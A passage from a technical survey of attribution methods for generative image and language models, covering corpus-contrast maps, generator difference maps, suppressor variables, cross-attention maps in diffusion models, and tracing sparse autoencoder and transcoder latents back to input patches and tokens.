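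A corpus can also consist of text. CLIP uses separate encoders to place images and captions in the same latent space, where a photograph lies close to a caption that describes it. Lin and colleagues replaced the corpus images with a single caption, "This is a photo of a P", where P is a word they chose. The foil was the same caption with another word in place of P, or a set of such captions, one for each of the other class names in CIFAR-100, a standard set of 100 image classes. The corpus and foil share the rest of the caption, so its effect should largely cancel.

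In a photograph of a bicycle and a car, the map for each word highlighted the object it named. Contrasting "bee" with "flower" highlighted the bee, and contrasting "mountain" with "clouds" separated the two, whereas the label-free map of the same landscape spread over both. Lin and colleagues judged these maps by eye. As with vectors from prompts, the caption brings in everything CLIP associates with the word, so the highlighted region may include more than the object.

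COCOA cannot explain a corpus if the model has learned nothing about what its examples have in common. Unfortunately, it will still produce a map. Suppose a VAE has 400 independent latent variables with a variance of 1, none of which differs systematically between corpus and foil. With 100 corpus images and 1,500 foil images, the unscaled means would still differ by a vector of length

√(400 × (1/100 + 1/1500)) ≈ 2.1,

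purely by chance, and any attribution method would turn this random direction into a picture. Lin and colleagues leave it to future work to detect such cases. A simple precaution is to compute the score for corpus and foil images that played no part in the averages. If the two groups score about the same, there is nothing to explain.

### One formula for all the targets

All these targets, and the concept score, are dot products between a representation and some reference vector r:

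T(x̃) = r · f(x̃), or, with normalisation, T(x̃) = r · f(x̃)/‖f(x̃)‖.

The reference vector determines the question. In the table, the gradients are those of the toy encoder at (2, 1, 0):

| Target | Reference vector r | Question | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent variable | 1 for that variable, 0 for the rest | What raises this latent variable? | (1, −1, 0) for h₁ |
| Sum of latent variables | 1 for every variable | What raises their total? | (1, 0, 1) |
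| Label-free importance | f(x), the input's own representation | What pushes the representation further the way it already points? | (1, 0, 1) |
| RELAX, normalised | f(x)/‖f(x)‖ | What keeps the representation pointing the same way? | (0, 0, 0), hence the masks |
| Concept score | Concept vector, here (1, −0.5) | What raises the concept score? | (1, −1.5, −0.5) |
| COCOA, normalised | Corpus mean minus foil mean, here (0.4, −0.8) | What makes the input more like the corpus than the foil? | (0.42, −0.85, −0.42) |

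The sum and label-free importance agree here only because both latent variables happen to equal 1.

This formula also shows which targets give the same map after the latent space is rotated. A vector computed from representations, such as f(x) or a difference of means, rotates with them, so the dot product stays the same. But a vector that picks out a single axis does not rotate with the representations, so the map changes. Maps of single latent variables therefore need some independent reason to think the axes are meaningful, such as the measurements in Attri-VAE.

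Without normalisation, a label-free map contains concept maps if the attribution method is linear. The vector f(x) is the sum of a part along a concept vector v and a part at right angles to it, and the part along v contributes the concept's map with weight (v · f(x))/‖v‖². If ‖v‖² is 4 and a face has a smile score v · f(x) of 6, its label-free map contains 1.5 times the smile map. If a label-free map is hard to read, one can subtract the maps of known concepts and look at what remains.

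A classifier's score also fits the formula. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to place images of the same class close together. These encoders don't output class scores, so the researchers fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's 512 output values and applied Grad-CAM to the score of the predicted class. That score is w · f(x) plus a constant, so r is the weight vector w, which the classifier learns from labels.

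Arrighi and colleagues found that, with 50 ImageNet classes, the contrastive model's maps changed less than an ordinary classifier's when they added slight noise to the image. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the maps before and after was 0.61 for the contrastive model and 0.38 for the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the scores were much closer, at 0.57 and 0.54. The training objective can thus affect how stable a map is, even with the same network design and attribution method. However, the contrastive model was also less accurate on the 50 classes (85.9% against 89.2%), which may have affected the comparison. Arrighi and colleagues leave explaining the representations without the extra classifier to future work.

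## What changes in the output when a concept is moved

The attributions so far describe the encoder. To explain the generator, one can move a face's latent representation along the smile vector, generate the face again and subtract the original version pixel by pixel. The difference shows which pixels the generator changes to produce a smile. The encoder may rely on different pixels to detect one, even if both networks work perfectly.

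### Difference maps and derivatives

For a latent representation z, a concept vector v and a step size α, the difference map is

G(z + αv) − G(z).

Subtracting G(z) instead of the photograph excludes reconstruction errors, as in GeoNaviDiff. A series of images at increasing values of α is called a latent traversal.

Dividing the difference by α and letting α shrink towards zero gives the derivative J_G(z)v, where J_G(z) is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every latent variable. For the face VAE, this matrix has 49,152 rows and 400 columns. Two passes through the generator, at z + εv and z − εv for a small ε, are enough to estimate J_G(z)v without computing the full matrix.

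The difference map adds up the derivatives along the way:

G(z + αv) − G(z) = ∫₀^α J_G(z + tv)v dt.

The derivative map and the difference map look alike if the derivative stays about the same along the path, but over a large step it often changes. Many generators end with a sigmoid function, which squeezes each pixel value into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a pixel's value before the sigmoid starts at 0 and rises by 1 per unit of α. For α = 3, the derivative predicts that the pixel will brighten by 0.75, but it brightens by only 0.45 because its final value cannot exceed 1. The derivative can also underestimate the change. If a pixel starts at −6 before the sigmoid and rises by 2 per unit, the derivative predicts an increase of 0.015 for α = 3, but the actual increase is 0.50. A derivative map of a closed mouth could therefore fail to show teeth that are obvious in the difference map.

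Movement causes a similar disagreement between the derivative and the difference map. If a white bar 10 pixels wide moves one pixel to the right per unit of α, the derivative is non-zero only at the bar's two edges. After a step of 20, the difference map shows the whole bar twice, dark where it was and bright where it is now.

A long step can also leave the region of latent space that training covered. A random vector from a standard Gaussian with 400 dimensions nearly always has a length between 18 and 22. A step of 20 at right angles to it raises the length to about 28, and the image generated there may have little to do with smiling. The starting point can also lie outside that region. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) used GAN inversion to edit real photographs with StyleGAN2. When the inversion could adjust more numbers independently, the reconstructions improved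 but the edited versions looked less natural, which they attribute to codes unlike those the GAN normally uses.

It therefore makes sense to compute the map for several step sizes in both directions and divide each map by its step. If the results agree, the derivative describes the concept well near this face. Other faces may have different maps, since J_G depends on z.

### Filters and patterns

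The encoder's map and the generator's map can contradict each other even in a tiny linear model. Let x₁ be the brightness of the mouth and x₂ the brightness of the forehead. A smile s brightens only the mouth, by showing teeth, while the lighting d brightens both:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

An encoder can recover the smile exactly by computing z = x₁ − x₂ = s. Its gradient is (1, −1), so a map of absolute values shows the forehead as bright as the mouth. But raising s by 1 with the lighting fixed changes the inputs by (1, 0). The forehead carries no information about the smile, and the encoder uses it only to cancel the lighting. Integrated Gradients has the same problem. With a baseline of zeros, smile s = 1 and lighting d = 2, it assigns 3 to the mouth and −2 to the forehead.

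Statisticians call an input like the forehead a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may still need a patient's age to classify a reading as high.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues analysed the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They distinguish between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, and a pattern, the way the signal shows up in the measurements. One can calculate the pattern by fitting a straight line that predicts each input from z. The slope for input i is

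aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, z) / Var(z).

If z = w · x, the covariances of all the inputs with z are Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The pattern is therefore

a = Σw / Var(z).

In the example, w = (1, −1). If the smile and the lighting are independent,

Cov(x₁, z) = Var(x₁) − Cov(x₁, x₂) = Var(s) + Var(d) − Var(d) = Var(s),

Cov(x₂, z) = Cov(x₁, x₂) − Var(x₂) = Var(d) − Var(d) = 0.

Since Var(z) = Var(s), the pattern is (1, 0), however much the lighting varies.

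*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the version of the formula for several latent variables, A = ΣWΣ_z⁻¹, to find which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder. The columns of W are the filters, and Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the latent variables. If there are as many latent variables as inputs and no information is lost, A is the inverse of Wᵀ, which is exactly what an accurate linear generator computes. Adding the lighting as a second latent variable to the example gives

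encoder: z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₂

generator: x₁ = z₁ + z₂, x₂ = z₂.

The coefficients that link z₁ to the two inputs are 1 and −1 in the encoder but 1 and 0 in the generator. They differ because the generator inverts the encoder, and the inverse of a matrix can have different coefficients from the matrix itself.

The pattern for a single latent variable differs from the generator's derivative if latent variables are correlated. If people in the data smile more often in bright light, then Cov(x₂, z) is positive and the pattern includes the forehead. Changing z₁ while holding z₂ fixed still doesn't change the forehead in the generator's output.

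| Map | Mouth and forehead | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder gradient | (1, −1) | Which pixels would change the smile score if someone altered them |
| Covariance pattern | (1, 0) | Which pixels vary with the smile score across the data |
| Generator derivative | (1, 0) | Which pixels the generator changes when the smile variable moves |

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes the same distinction between a feature's influence on a model and its statistical relation to the target. Which map to use depends on its purpose. The gradient is needed to find out whether retouching the forehead could fool the encoder. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates. A sensor that only helps to cancel noise could have a large filter weight, so relying on filter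 weights for this decision would be dangerous.

A pattern can also include pixels that the encoder doesn't use. If the cheeks rise with every smile but the encoder uses only the mouth and forehead, the cheeks belong to the pattern even though altering them would not affect the score.

Nonlinear models have suppressors too. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the task is to tell whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best score is

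(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the model's gradient is (1, 2, 1), so x₃, which is pure noise, seems as important as x₁. The paper's method, PatternLocal, approximates the model with a linear one near the input and applies the covariance formula there, which correctly gives x₃ zero importance.

For the face VAE, one could compute the smile scores of a few thousand photographs and fit a line that predicts each pixel's value from the score. This requires no generator, so it gives an independent check on the difference map, provided the faces are aligned. The fit should use the score v · z, because using the "smiling" label would describe the dataset instead of the model. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* makes this point about a model that estimates age from brain scans, where the formula uses predicted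 age, not real age.

### Changing single units in the generator

Moving along a concept vector usually changes many latent variables at once. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) instead changed individual units inside the generator. They studied GANs that generate scenes such as churches and conference rooms, mostly in a layer with 512 units, each of which outputs a small grid of activations. They enlarged each grid to the size of the image and compared its active area with the objects that a segmentation network had outlined. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. One unit in a dining-room GAN matched tables of many shapes and colours, with an IoU of 0.34.

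A unit that is active wherever there is a tree need not cause the tree. Bau and colleagues therefore forced a set of units on, by setting them to a fixed typical value, or off, by setting them to zero, and measured

average causal effect = tree pixels with the units on − tree pixels with the units off,

averaged over images and locations. There are far too many sets of 20 units to try them all. They instead trained a strength between 0 and 1 for each unit, to make the effect large while keeping the strengths small, and ranked the units by strength.

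In a GAN that generates conference rooms, switching off one set of 20 units removed most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Switching off the sets for tables and chairs only made those objects smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN has not learned to generate a conference room without chairs. They also spent about 10 minutes looking at images to find 20 units that produced visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet inception distance to real images from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas switching off 20 random units barely changed it (43.17).

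The effect also depends on location. Forcing on the units for doors in church scenes added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the wall, but never to the sky or trees, where later layers suppressed the change. A difference map that shows no effect in one image therefore doesn't prove that the units, or a concept vector, have no effect in others.

Wu and colleagues used the generator's derivative to find local controls in StyleGAN2. The face version has 6,048 style channels, numbers that each control the strength of one grid of activations. For 1,000 generated images, they computed the derivative of the image with respect to each channel and compared the most affected pixels with segmented regions such as hair or mouth. They counted a channel as local if one region was the best match in most images and no other region was the best match more than half as often. In the face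 model, 1,871 channels (31%) were local, compared with 8% in a model of bedrooms.

They then looked for channels that control a given attribute. They ranked channels by how far each channel's average value in example images with the attribute was from its average in all generated images, relative to the spread among the examples. With 1,000 examples per attribute, they found a controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes, including grey hair. They found none for attributes such as "young" and "chubby", probably because these involve several changes at once. For the three attributes they tested with fewer images, 10 to 30 examples were often enough.

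*Attribute Dependency* measures the side effects of moving an image along any concept vector. For example, one moves a face until a classifier's score for grey hair has risen by a set amount, then averages the changes in the scores for other attributes, each divided by that score's usual spread. Single style channels had smaller side effects than the directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN for all three attributes compared (gender, grey hair and lipstick). A large value may mean that a difference map mixes several concepts. However, the classifiers were trained on photographs in which attributes are correlated, so a score for "young" might fall just because the hair turned grey.

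### Prompt words as inputs

In a text-to-image model, the inputs are words, so the closest equivalent of a difference map is to change a word and regenerate the image from the same initial noise. But in pilot experiments with Stable Diffusion, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022, *What the DAAM*) found that even minor changes to the input produced very different images. They also ruled out gradients, which would need a backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step. Differentiating forwards along one word's vector would cover all pixels at once, but because the system is so unstable, the result would hold only for tiny changes.

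They used cross-attention instead, the mechanism through which words enter the U-Net. Each location in the image has a query vector q, and each word has a key vector k. The weights of the words at that location are

softmax(q · k₁/√d, q · k₂/√d, …),

where d is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the values into positive numbers that add up to 1. A larger weight means that more of that word's information goes into the location. The U-Net does this in many layers, each with several parallel copies called heads. DAAM enlarges all the weight maps for a word to the size of the image and adds them up over heads, layers and denoising steps.

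Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions, outlined the objects by hand and compared the outlines with DAAM's maps. The mean IoU was 64.8% for 80 common kinds of object. Marking the whole image as the object would have scored 20.4%, and networks trained on outlined photographs scored 79% to 84%. People rated the maps for words without a clear outline, such as "running", and the average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5 depending on the part of speech.

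One experiment compares a word's map with the word's effect on the image. In the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When the researchers changed only the adjective to "wooden", holding the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout, the shed turned wooden too. The broad map therefore matched the word's influence, although it would score badly against an outline of the shovel.

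Tang and colleagues also found that images generated from prompts with two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", were less likely to show both when the two words' maps overlapped. Both objects appeared in over 70% of images with little overlap and in at most 36% of those with a lot. This doesn't show that overlap causes an object to go missing, because if the model draws only one animal, both maps may cover it.

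Later work handles the weights differently from DAAM. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) gives priority to the heads most relevant to a concept instead of taking a plain average, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the denoising steps separate to show how a word's region develops.

Newer image generators such as Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer that updates the vectors of words and image patches together. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model extra words, such as "dragon" or "sky", that need not be in the prompt. These concept tokens take in information from the image patches and from each other, but the patches and the prompt ignore them, so adding them doesn't change the picture. To map where each concept appears in the picture, the method takes the dot product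 between each patch's output vector and each concept's output vector, applies a softmax over the concepts, and averages over layers.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs, which they encoded and mixed with noise before running the model. The scores are mean IoU in per cent:

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
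| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Cross-attention | Flux | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

The two Flux rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same model. The output vectors apparently contain more precise information about where objects are than the attention weights do. In the single-object tests, all the methods received the name of the object in the photograph, which made the task easier than finding an unknown object.

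These scores show that the model represents where a dog is and that the maps can recover that location, but not that the word "dog" caused those pixels. The photographs came from a camera, and the concept tokens are designed not to affect the image. An object's outline is also the wrong standard for influence, as the rusty shovel shows. Testing whether a prompt word affects a region requires changing the word and comparing the images.

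### Naming latent variables in words

People usually name a latent variable by looking at a traversal. Zhu, Kanjiani and colleagues (2025), in *LatentExplainer*, hand this job to a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text:

1. For a VAE, set the latent variable to −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 while the others stay fixed, and generate the five images.
2. Change another latent variable and repeat the traversal, which gives a second row of images.
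3. Tell the language model what the VAE's training implies about the rows. For a model trained for disentanglement, the prompt states that both rows show the same pattern of change despite other variations.
4. Ask for the pattern in one sentence, or "No clear explanation" if there is none.
5. Repeat the question several times and compute the average cosine similarity between all pairs of answers.
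6. If the average is at least 0.2617, keep the answer most similar to the others. Otherwise, report that there is no clear explanation.

For diffusion models, the traversal is

z + γ[G(z + zᵢ) − G(z)],

where zᵢ is a latent direction, G is the diffusion decoder and γ increases from image to image.

Zhu and colleagues counted a latent variable as having a clear pattern if at least two of three annotators saw one, and set the threshold to match these judgements. The annotators also wrote the reference descriptions. BLEU measures how much the short word sequences in a generated description overlap with those in the references, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a disentangled VAE trained on faces, BLEU rose from 11.1 with GPT-4o alone to 29.9 with the full method. The method scored 6.1 without the information about training and 22.0 without the uncertainty filter. For simple shapes (dSprites), however,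 adding the filter lowered BLEU from 17.2 to 12.6.

These gains are hard to interpret. BLEU measures similarity in wording, and the annotators saw the same images and prompts as the language model. If a prompt is wrong that two rows share a pattern, the annotators and the model may both describe one that isn't there. Zhu and colleagues also chose the threshold using all the datasets they report results on, so the filter may do worse on new ones.

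Answers can also agree and still be wrong, because a language model, like a person, may overlook a fainter change every time. One explanation, with a certainty score of 0.61, described a church as growing in "complexity and grandeur", which could cover changes in height, ornament or camera angle. Even an accurate name describes only the generator. In the mouth and forehead example, a traversal of z would rightly suggest the name "smile", although brightening just the forehead of a photograph would lower its smile score.

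## Tracing sparse autoencoder latents back to patches and tokens

Every concept vector described so far required labels, prompts or hours of looking at generated images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts thousands of candidate concepts at once from a trained model's activations, without labels. People usually name each candidate by looking at the image patches or words where it is most active. This can mislead them in a model with attention, because other parts of the input may be causing the activity.

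### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

Let h be the vector that a transformer computes for one image patch or text token at a given layer. A single number in h often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than h has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. An SAE tries to undo the overlap by rewriting h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

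z = relu(W_e(h − b)), ĥ = W_d z + b′.

The vector z has many more entries than h, and each entry is one SAE latent. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction of h, and the other term penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Some SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Sparsity matters because overlapping directions interfere. Suppose three concepts in a two-dimensional space have directions 120 degrees apart, namely (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the SAE uses these directions both to detect the concepts and to rebuild h. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, then h = (2, 0) and the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero, and the SAE recovers h exactly. If the first two concepts are present with strength 1 each, the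 dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right latents are active but only at half strength.

Each SAE latent has a row wᵢ of W_e, which determines how active the latent is, and a column dᵢ of W_d, which is the direction it adds to ĥ. Before the relu, the latent's value is wᵢ · h minus a constant, so it is a concept score with wᵢ as the concept vector. The attribution methods for concept scores therefore apply, although the relu makes the gradient zero wherever the latent is inactive. A latent may not match a human concept, and a second training run may not produce the same latents, which is a problem for the controls discussed later.

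### The active patch may not be the cause

An SAE processes each patch's vector separately, so every latent has a map of activations over the image. But attention has already mixed information between patches. Suppose that after an attention layer, a latent's activation is 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ at patch 1 and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ at patch 2, where x₁ and x₂ come from the original patches. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the activation is 1.9 at patch 1 and 1.5 at patch 2. The map is highest at patch 1, even though most of the activation there comes from patch 2. With the attention weights fixed, setting x₁ to zero lowers the activation at patch 1 only to 1.8, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 0.1.

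Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, look for the cause with a method called CaFE. They trained an SAE for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, an image encoder that cuts photographs into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. To explain a latent in a photograph, CaFE has these steps:

1. Find the patch where the latent is most active.
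2. Use the activation at that patch as the explanation target.
3. Attribute it to the image patches, by going back through the SAE's encoder and then through the layers of CLIP.
4. Treat the patches with the highest attributions as the evidence for the latent, which the method calls its effective receptive field.

They prefer AttnLRP for the attribution. It is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with extra rules for attention, where the model multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. They also tried Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and the plain gradient.

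Han and colleagues named one latent "Despair". It was most active at a patch of bare floor in the background, but the attribution pointed to some spilled pills. According to Han and colleagues, this latent is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A "roaring face" latent likewise needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Attribution scores for individual patches can suggest such a combination, but confirming it requires a further check, such as covering the pills and the face separately.

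To compare the methods, the researchers started with a blank image, inserted patches in order of importance, and measured how quickly the latent's activation recovered. In all the layers they tested, patches that CaFE ranked highly restored the activation faster than the patches where the latent was most active. AttnLRP performed best of the four attribution methods. CaFE's advantage was modest for latents whose activity already coincided with their meaning, so attribution mainly helps with latents whose activity does not.

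Han and colleagues estimated how common non-local latents are by inspecting the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. They counted a latent as non-local if its most active patches did not match the evidence that CaFE found. The few they found before layer 9 were active only at the class token, an extra vector that summarises the image and has no location. The share of non-local latents peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

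Even if the 100 latents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%. They probably were not, because the SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, whose early latents are trained to work as a small SAE by themselves, so the first 100 tend to represent broader concepts than the rest. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the judgements were subjective. CLIP's image encoder is not a generative model, so the 14% does not carry over to the encoder of a VAE or the network in a diffusion model.

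### From a latent to the words of a prompt

For text, the attribution follows from the chain rule. Let e_t be the embedding of token t, and h the vector at the layer and position of the SAE latent. If latent i is active,

∂zᵢ/∂e_t = wᵢ · ∂h/∂e_t,

and if it is inactive, the derivative is zero. This gives one number per dimension of the embedding. Taking the dot product with e_t turns them into one score per token, and Integrated Gradients works as well if one can settle on a baseline. In a model that predicts the next token, attention only looks backwards, so tokens after the latent's position always get zero.

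Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, use a weighted version for all latents together:

Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ × ∂zᵢ/∂eₖ,

where k runs over the numbers in the token embeddings and ψᵢ is the importance of latent i for the model's prediction. Setting ψᵢ to 1 for one latent and 0 for the rest gives the derivative above. Their model was ModernBERT, which reads text but does not write it, fine-tuned to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls. It was right 72% of the time.

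The weighted sum differs from the derivative of a single latent because it combines the effect of words on latents with the effect of latents on the diagnosis. If a word raises two latents equally and their importances are +1 and −1, the word's score is zero even though both latents depend on it. Mamalakis and colleagues judged their explanations mainly by sparsity and stability. They also trained a network to combine several attribution methods, with those same measures in its training objective. The network's good scores are therefore weak evidence that the highlighted words drive the latents.

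### Which tokens a latent reads and writes

A gradient holds for one prompt. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights, so they need no prompts at all. They compute two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

read score = wᵢ · (the token's embedding),

write score = dᵢ, after normalisation, · (the token's unembedding).

A token's unembedding is the vector the model uses to score that token as a possible next word. A high read score means the token's embedding, if it reaches the latent's layer, makes the latent more active. A high write score means an active latent makes the model more likely to output the token. For one latent in layer 27 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, for example, words such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" have the highest write scores.

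Liu and Deng counted a latent as having a clear meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. Based on write scores, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models qualified, on average across layers. This share depends on the thresholds, which they set at the median of one chosen layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed with other thresholds. Some of the remaining latents strongly affect which positions the next layer attends to, without favouring any recognisable group of words.

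In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in the earliest layers had clear read scores, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The share of latents with clear write scores rose from near zero at the start to over 50% in the last layer. In the Gemma-2 models, both kinds of clear score were common in the early and late layers. However, Gemma-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, and wᵢ and dᵢ point in similar directions in its SAEs, so a latent's read list there may largely repeat its write list.

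Liu and Deng tested the write scores by switching latents off. Removing a latent with a clear meaning changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of matched size at the same position. No comparable test supports the read scores, because switching a latent off doesn't show what the latent depends on. The read scores also ignore context. By the middle of a model, attention and other layers have greatly changed the token's vector, so the gradient is a better guide there.

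### Attribution graphs

The gradient summarizes all the steps between a token and a latent in one number. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trace the individual steps using transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the parts that process each token's vector separately) from its input. Both use only a few active latents out of many. *Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

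For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values the model computed. The effect of one latent s on a later latent t is then linear, and its contribution is

A = (activation of s) × (derivative of t's value before its threshold with respect to s).

A token contributes in the same way, through its embedding. All the contributions to a latent add up to its value before the threshold, so averaging gradients along a path is unnecessary. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between tokens, latents and possible outputs.

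For example, an 18-layer model continued the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents for outputting their initials, which support "DAG". Suppressing the latents for a word weakened those for its initial, as the graph predicted.

To find how much a latent depends on a token along all paths, the researchers take the absolute values of the contributions to each latent and rescale them to add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path and add the results. Suppose a latent gets 20% of its input directly from "Digital", 50% from an earlier latent and 30% from an untraceable source. If the earlier latent gets 60% of its input from "Digital", the token's total share is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Because of the absolute values, this share doesn't show whether the token raises or lowers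 the latent's activation.

The untraceable source is a real part of the method. Transcoders do not predict the MLP outputs perfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues add the differences to the graph as "error nodes". These have no inputs, and tracing stops when it reaches one. Several measurements indicate how much this leaves out:

- The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million.
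- When transcoders replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model without any correction, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts. These were prompts where the model had been right but less than 80% confident.
- In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output led back to input tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% led back to tokens.

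Because the attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, it shows what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects the attention weights. A token with a low score in an attribution graph may therefore still matter. A CaFE map can include effects that act through the attention weights, since CaFE doesn't need fixed attention.

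The transcoders could also reach the right output through different steps from the model's. To check this, the researchers switched off latents in the original model and compared the changes in later latents with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they compared whole patterns of change, the match was reasonable one layer later, but errors built up over further layers. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. The software, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effect of every input token on every active transcoder latent, for open models with trained transcoders.

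### From latents to outputs

Finding which latents influence an output is a separate step from finding which inputs influence a latent. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) score each latent by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. On questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, switching off the ten most active latents left 92% of the answers exactly right, while switching off the ten with the highest gradient-based scores left only 51%. So a latent can be very active and have a clear cause in the prompt, yet have little effect on the answer.

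*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP finds the latents that matter. The experiment used sentences from film reviews and GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, with an SAE of 32,768 latents at layer 7. A probe, which is a separate classifier, predicted from the SAE latents whether a review was positive. SHAP explained the probe's output in terms of those latents, but did not explain the latents in terms of words.

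For cases with a known answer, they edited sentences, either by deleting the one word that expressed a sentiment or by adding a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether the attribution scores picked out the latents whose activations had changed. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance:

| Score for each latent | Insertion | Removal |
|---|---|---|
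| SHAP for the edited sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Weight in the probe | 0.610 | 0.503 |

SHAP did well above chance for insertions but not for removals. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many latents, each of which changes too little to detect. There may be a simpler reason too. For a linear probe, the SHAP value of latent j is

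weight of j × (activation of j − its average activation).

If deleting a word switches a latent off, its activation in the edited sentence is zero, so the formula cannot distinguish it from thousands of latents that were never active. Explaining the difference between the original and the edited sentence would avoid this problem but, as Xie and Al-Moubayed note, it would also make the test circular.

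They also changed latents inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its relative scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. With a small neural network as the probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none reliably predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right. However, the low correlations do not necessarily mean that SHAP explained the probe incorrectly, because the interventions measured effects on GPT-2, and a latent may matter to one and not the other.

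A similar test for the step from inputs to latents would attribute one latent's activation to the words of the edited sentence and check whether the inserted words receive the highest attribution scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not run this test, so their results are not evidence for or against token-level attributions of SAE latents.

### SAE latents in an image generator

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can generate an image in a single denoising step. They chose the four transformer blocks in its U-Net that seemed to affect the image most, out of the 11 that take in the text prompt. Each SAE splits up what its block adds to the vector at every location of a 16 by 16 grid. They used 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million training vectors per block, and each SAE had 5,120 latents.

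To locate a latent, they enlarged its 16 by 16 grid of activations to the size of the image and laid it over the picture as a heatmap. They then changed the latent and generated the image again, in two ways:

- They made the latent stronger or weaker in proportion to its activation at each location, by adding β × activation × dᵢ to the block's output.
- They gave the model an empty prompt and replaced the block's whole contribution with this one latent.

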